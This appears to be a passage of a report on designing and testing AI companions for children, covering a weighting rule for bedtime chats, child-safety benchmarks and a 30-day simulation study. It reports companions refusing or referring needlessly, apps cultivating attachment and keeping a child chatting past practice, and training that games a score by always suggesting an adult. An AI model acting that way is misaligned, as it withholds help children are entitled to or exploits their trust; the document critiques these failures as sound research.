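A companion should refer a child to a person when the right answer depends on a fact it can't check and a mistake could do serious harm. It also can't check whether a friend was being rude, but a wrong guess about that would do little harm. The developer also has to build a route for these referrals. Egal and Taskin (2026), in *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says*, point out that existing safety classifiers, the programs that label dangerous messages, only block, filter or refuse. A classifier that correctly recognised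 a report of abuse might suppress the message. A useful route would include a helpline that answers in the child's country and a choice of adults that leaves out anyone who may be causing the harm.

Every setting also needs a review date, because otherwise a companion may go on treating a 15-year-old as she was at 12. 5Rights observes that predictions about a 16-year-old based on data from age 8 would be neither fair nor reliable. At each birthday, the developer could raise the default weight, loosen limits the child has outgrown, and delete old memories the child doesn't choose to keep. A child could also ask for an earlier review.

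### From elements to rules, features and tests

General comment No. 14 lists seven elements of a best-interests assessment, which a team can use to check that it has left nothing out. The table gives one example for each.

| Element | Behaviour rule | Product feature | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The child's views | Ask what the child wants before advising, and give a reason for any refusal | A complaint button that reaches a person | Children of different ages try to complain; auditors check what changed |
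| Identity | Explore questions of identity without steering the child, and don't bring up an old self-description unprompted | A page where the child can see and delete memories | Reviewers compare replies to the same question from children of different sexes, faiths and countries |
| Family environment and relations | Help the child repair relationships, and never encourage secrecy or compete for time | No messages that call the child back to the app | Researchers compare time spent with people in person across two versions of the product |
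| Care, protection and safety | When a child hints at being hurt, ask one open question and offer help outside the app | A direct route to a helpline or a safe adult | Simulated children disclose harm indirectly; experts score the replies |
| Vulnerability | Take more care after a disclosure, without labelling the child | Extra support that needs no diagnosis | Analysts report results for lonely, disabled and minority-language children separately |
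| Health | Give accurate information suited to the child's age | Ordinary chat winds down at bedtime; emergency help stays on | Researchers compare children's sleep across two versions |
| Education | Offer a hint before an answer, and let the child lead in play | A "let me try first" setting | Researchers see what the child can do without the companion |

A team that wrote only the behaviour rules could easily miss problems with the companion's notifications, which might interrupt a minor's dinner with friends even if the companion recommended seeing friends in every conversation.

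### A weighting rule, with numbers

A simple rule illustrates how the aims and the child's wish could combine. It is an illustration, not a published method, and all the numbers are invented. Among the permitted actions, meaning those that break no hard constraint and don't call for referral, the developer would have the companion choose the one with the highest value of

w·P + (1 − w)·D

Here P is how well the action fits the child's wish and D is its expected developmental benefit, both from 0 to 10. The weight w lies between 0 and 1. The formula does not include the company's revenue.

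At midnight on a school night, a user writes, "I'm not tired. Keep talking." The conversation is pleasant and nobody is in danger. Suppose w is 0.2 for a 10-year-old and 0.6 for a 16-year-old. Continuing has a lower D for the 10-year-old, who needs more sleep and is less able to stop without help.

| Action | P | D at 10 | Score at 10 | D at 16 | Score at 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue for as long as the user likes | 10 | 1 | 2.8 | 3 | **7.2** |
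| Finish the topic within ten minutes, then stop | 5 | 7 | **6.6** | 7 | 5.8 |
| Stop at once | 0 | 8 | 6.4 | 6 | 2.4 |

For the 10-year-old, continuing scores 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8 and winding down scores 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 7 = 6.6, so the companion should finish the topic and say goodnight. For the 16-year-old, continuing scores 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 3 = 7.2, so the companion should carry on, perhaps after mentioning the time once.

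Continuing beats winding down when w is greater than G / (G + 5), where G is the developmental advantage of winding down and 5 is the difference in P. The threshold is 6/11, or about 0.55, for the 10-year-old and 4/9, or about 0.44, for the 16-year-old. Changing w or D can reverse either answer:

| Case | w | D: continue | D: wind down | Score: continue | Score: wind down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
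| Aged 10, as before | 0.2 | 1 | 7 | 2.8 | **6.6** |
| Aged 10, but the developer gives her a 16-year-old's weight | 0.6 | 1 | 7 | **6.4** | 5.8 |
| Aged 16, as before | 0.6 | 3 | 7 | **7.2** | 5.8 |
| Aged 16, upset after a break-up | 0.4 | 3 | 7 | 5.8 | **6.2** |
| Aged 16, upset, and would otherwise lie awake | 0.4 | 5 | 5 | **7.0** | 5.0 |
| Aged 16, calm, with an exam at nine | 0.6 | 0 | 8 | 6.0 | **6.2** |

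Her distress over the break-up lowers w, but it may also raise the value of talking if she would otherwise lie awake alone. A developer can't tell from the formula which effect is larger.

Nobody can estimate D precisely enough for the difference between 6.2 and 6.0 to matter, and stopping at once would become the best choice for the 10-year-old if w fell below about 0.17. The companion clearly shouldn't keep her talking, but whether it stops now or in ten minutes is a matter of judgement, and she could reasonably be allowed to choose.

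The stakes also count twice, because a harmful action has a low D and high stakes reduce w. Double counting makes sense for harm that is hard to reverse, but it would make the companion more cautious about bedtimes and guitars than anyone intended.

### Whether a wish and a benefit can share a scale

The formula adds a wish to a developmental benefit as though they had a common unit. Suppose the team measured D from 0 to 20 instead, doubling every value and changing nothing else. The calm 16-year-old would then score 8.4 for continuing and 8.6 for winding down, which reverses the answer even though her wish and her need for sleep haven't changed.

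Philosophers call values incommensurable when no common scale measures them. One sign is that a small improvement to one option doesn't settle a hard choice. A designer may be unable to say whether an evening of freedom or an extra hour of sleep is better for a 16-year-old. If the two were exactly equal, five more minutes of sleep should make sleep the better option, but most people would still be unsure.

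A defender of the formula could reply that every product makes such trade-offs anyway, and that numbers at least make them explicit. A company that lets 16-year-olds chat past midnight, for example, has accepted some loss of sleep in exchange for some freedom. That is a good reason to write the numbers down, but it doesn't show that any particular numbers are correct.

A rule that takes considerations in a fixed order needs no exchange rate. In its strictest form it would be absurd, though. If development always came first, a 17-year-old could never choose anything slightly worse for him, and if wishes always came first, the 10-year-old would stay up. A more sensible version sets a floor:

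1. Rule out any action that breaks a hard constraint.
2. Rule out any action whose developmental benefit is below a floor, which is lower for children with more capacity.
3. Choose the remaining action that best fits the child's wish.
4. If two fit equally well, choose the one with the greater benefit.

With a floor of 4 for the 10-year-old or an upset teenager, and 2 for a calm 16-year-old, this rule gives the same answer as the formula in five of the six cases. The exception is the 10-year-old whom the developer treats as a 16-year-old. The formula would keep her talking, but the rule would not, because a D of 1 is below even the lower floor. The rule also still works if the units change, because it never compares a wish with a benefit.

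Using a floor also has drawbacks. A tiny difference around the floor can change the outcome, and above it a slight preference overrides a large benefit. If a boy slightly prefers chatting to going to a party where he might make friends, the companion would keep chatting. The formula, with equal weights, could favour the party. A developer could reduce this problem by having the companion mention the party before following his wish.

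For a live product, the fixed order with a floor is the better practical choice because a team can write it in words, an auditor can check it, and a child can understand "you choose, unless it would do you real harm".

The weighted sum is more useful in a design meeting, where people can use it to see whether they disagree about the child's capacity or about the value of sleep.

### How researchers test systems for children now

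Researchers mostly test language models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts and a method for scoring the replies. *MinorBench* scores models on refusing unsafe or inappropriate requests from children. *Safe-Child-LLM* (Jiao, Murali and Afroogh, 2025) uses separate prompts for ages 7–12 and 13–17. A model could score well on either by refusing many requests. Later benchmarks cover more than refusal, but they all score the model's replies, not the child's development.

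| Benchmark | Ages | What earns a good score | Coverage of development |
|---|---|---|---|
| MinorBench | Minors | Refusing unsuitable requests | None |
| Safe-Child-LLM | 7–12, 13–17 | Handling adversarial prompts safely | Separate age bands |
| SproutBench | 0–6, 7–12, 13–18 | Safety, age fit, educational value, emotional support and interactivity | Qualities of the reply |
| CAREBench | Minors, and people who target them | Refusing, calming or redirecting | Emotional dependency |
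| KIDBench | 7–11 | Six qualities, including developmental fit and emotional support | Qualities of the reply, over as many as five turns |
| KORA | 7–9, 10–12, 13–17 | Handling 26 risks well | Attachment, and doing the child's thinking |

*SproutBench* (Xing, Wei and colleagues, 2025) claims to have moved from "risk avoidance" to "development promotion", but its prompts are still adversarial and include attempts to cheat or get round restrictions. The top scorer among 47 models was a version of Llama 2, an old model with a reputation for refusing harmless requests. The paper also says in one passage that a language model assigned the scores and in another that child psychologists did, which makes the results hard to interpret.

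KIDBench comes closer to testing development. Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026), in *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, gave 13 models questions that a child might ask and marked down bare refusals for lack of guidance. When the models had no hint that the user was a child, 88% of their replies were a poor fit for the age group. Telling them the child's age raised the average score by 1.67 points on a five-point scale. In longer conversations, weaker models got worse mainly by offering less emotional support and giving generic refusals, which a benchmark that rewarded refusal might have counted as an improvement.

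KORA, an open-source project, found a similar effect of age. Herlin's *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety and the Results are Concerning* reports that scores rose by 26 points on average when the models had information that the user was a child. Without that information, the models scored only 27% on parasocial attachment (a one-sided bond with the chatbot) and 14% on "cognitive atrophy". An overall score can hide such weaknesses. In Herlin's *How Product Builders are Using KORA to Make Their Apps Safer*, one company's product scored 88.3% overall but 61.9% on developmental risk.

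*CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) covers emotional dependency, and seven leading models failed on between 2% and 58% of its 500 prompts. By design, it leaves needless refusal to other benchmarks, so a companion that responded to every personal disclosure with a referral could score very well. Pairs of parents agreed on whether a reply was acceptable only 78% of the time, so even the human standard is uncertain.

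One serious gap concerns children who are being hurt by someone else. Egal and Taskin examined 174 categories in 17 safety taxonomies and benchmarks. Of the 144 they could classify, 104 described the model's output and none described a user's report of harm by another person. They then sent five invented messages to six chat products. In one, a child asking for homework help mentioned violence at home in passing. None of the 30 replies included the open, non-leading question that child interviewers recommend, although all six products recognised abuse when the child said it was happening to a friend. The test was small, but a developer could easily add such messages to its own tests.

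Testing the model alone also misses the product around it. In KORA's *We Evaluated the AI Apps Kids Use Most*, simulated children held 1,144 conversations with 11 apps, and 47% of the conversations received a failing grade. Ten apps accepted a child's full name, address and school routine without any caution. KORA also ran 22 checks on each app's visible design, such as its sign-up process and settings. The apps generally looked safer on these checks than in conversation, so a developer needs both kinds of test.

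Reports of actual harm support the same conclusion. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) coded 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving AI and children, and linked harm more often to misuse, governance and how organisations deployed systems than to defects in a model. The proportions are provisional because news reports are a skewed sample and the coders agreed only moderately about causes. Their point that a relationship with a companion can end in harm without any single reply crossing a safety threshold doesn't depend on those proportions.

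### Thirty days with a simulated child

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions*, tried to capture this slower kind of harm by simulating month-long relationships in which one language model played the user and another the companion. Each day, the software wrote a new scene and supplied memories of earlier ones. After the scene, it adjusted the user's psychological traits, such as separation anxiety, by at most 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

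GPT-4.1 scored each day from 0, for actively deceiving or endangering the user, to 4, for a safe reply that also offered good guidance. After a score of 0 or 1, the software looked for earlier replies that had led to the problem and took a point off them. Three experts independently scored 100 episodes, and their consensus agreed well with GPT-4.1's scores (weighted kappa of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement).

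The companions ran on GPT-5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini-3.1-pro, Qwen3-235B-A22B and MiniMax-M2.5. The users were aged 3–6, 7–13, 14–18 or 19–29, with six risks for each age group and three levels of vulnerability. This produced 432 relationships and 12,960 simulated days.

Average scores were about 2.9 for ages 3–6, 3.2 for both 7–13 and 14–18, and 2.6 for young adults. The models handled explicit dangers fairly well but did worse at avoiding the role of an unquestioned authority, especially with the youngest users, and at discouraging dependence. When 14- to 18-year-olds tested the limits of intimacy, all six models did worst with moderately vulnerable users, who probed gradually. A developer who tested only with openly distressed users would miss this weakness.

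Shen and colleagues conclude that short tests overestimate safety, and that a test needs about 20 days, or 140 exchanges, to give a stable result. By day 30, between 38% and 56% of each model's relationships had an average score at least as high as on the first day. This percentage can fall even if the companion never gets worse. If a companion scored 4 on nine days out of ten and 3 on the others, at random, only about 14% of its relationships would pass on day 30, because a single 3 permanently lowers the average of any relationship that starts with a 4. Average scores for each day would be better evidence of decline.

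Comparisons between ages are also uncertain, because different language models simulated users of different ages and the companion had a different persona for each group. The companion was a study tutor for 7- to 13-year-olds, for example, and a confidante called "Sister Lucy" for adolescents.

Simulated children can still show what a companion will say in a given situation, as often as a developer likes and without exposing a real child to it. *Evaluating LLM Safety Across Child Development Stages* (2025) uses them for the same ethical reason. If a companion encourages a plausible simulated 13-year-old to keep secrets from her parents, the developer has found a real defect. A good result is weaker evidence, because real children may behave in ways the simulation didn't cover, and KORA states that its simulated children may not talk like real ones. A simulation also can't show that a companion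 makes children lonelier, because another program determines how attached the simulated user becomes.

### How the target can fail

A team may optimise a measure that is only a proxy for the child's welfare. Herlin reports that the best predictor of a model's KORA score was how often it suggested involving a trusted adult, which accounted for 77% of the variation between models. A developer who trained for this could raise the score with a companion that answered every worry by telling the child to talk to an adult. Arif and colleagues had a related problem with their child-friendly model, because the same language model shaped both its training and its automatic score. They acknowledged this and asked people to compare replies. All three raters preferred the new model to a strong rival more often than not, though by smaller margins than a perfect score would suggest. Developers should likewise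 keep some measures out of training and use them only for checking.

Needless referral is a failure even when it looks responsible. Egal and Taskin note that children say things like "my dad yelled at me" all the time. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 conversations contain a real disclosure of abuse, and that a detector catches 90 of them but wrongly flags 2% of the rest. The detector would produce 2,088 alerts, and about 4% would be correct. Reporting them all would swamp child-protection services and put many families under suspicion. An open-ended question from the companion is far less disruptive than an alert, and the answer may show which children need help.

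Referring a child to the wrong person is worse. Arif and colleagues looked at 65 replies to children whom a parent or relative might be harming. About a quarter recommended turning to a parent or family member without a caveat, and only 31% clearly suggested an adult outside the situation.

A target can also impose one idea of a normal child on everyone. A rule that rewards independence from parents may suit one family in Oslo and offend another in Lahore, or even another family in Oslo. Writing a separate rule for each country only partly solves this, because people within a country also disagree. When Arif and colleagues asked raters from four countries which replies suited their own culture, observed agreement between raters from the same country ranged from 33% in Nigeria to 62% in China. Translation doesn't solve it either, although benchmarks such as Cohere Labs Community's *Talking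 to a 4-Year-Old*, which covers 23 languages, can show where a model performs badly. The hard constraints should be the same everywhere, but for the aims, a companion can ask how things work in the child's family instead of guessing from the country.

Better estimates of capacity and benefit require more information, so a developer could end up monitoring a child's moods, friendships and sleep in the name of care. In the midnight example, any weight below 0.55 gives the same answer for the 10-year-old, so measuring her maturity more precisely would be pointless. This suggests that a company should collect information only if it could change what the companion does. It should study sleep and friendships in volunteers, not in every user.

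The formula leaves out revenue, but commercial pressure can still influence the people who choose its numbers. Raising the 10-year-old's weight from 0.2 to 0.6 keeps her in the app, and a company could describe the change as respect for her autonomy. One app that KORA tested told a lonely 10-year-old, "I'd choose you every day", and another played along when a teenager skipped sports practice to keep talking to it. Outside testers may also depend on the industry. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of Common Sense Media, gets some of its funding from makers of products it evaluates, though it says it keeps full editorial control.

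The people who set the weights and floors should therefore not be responsible for growth. The company should consult children and get outside review on these numbers, as it should for the companion's other rules. If a revision makes minors spend more time with the companion, the company should have to show that the revision also benefited them.
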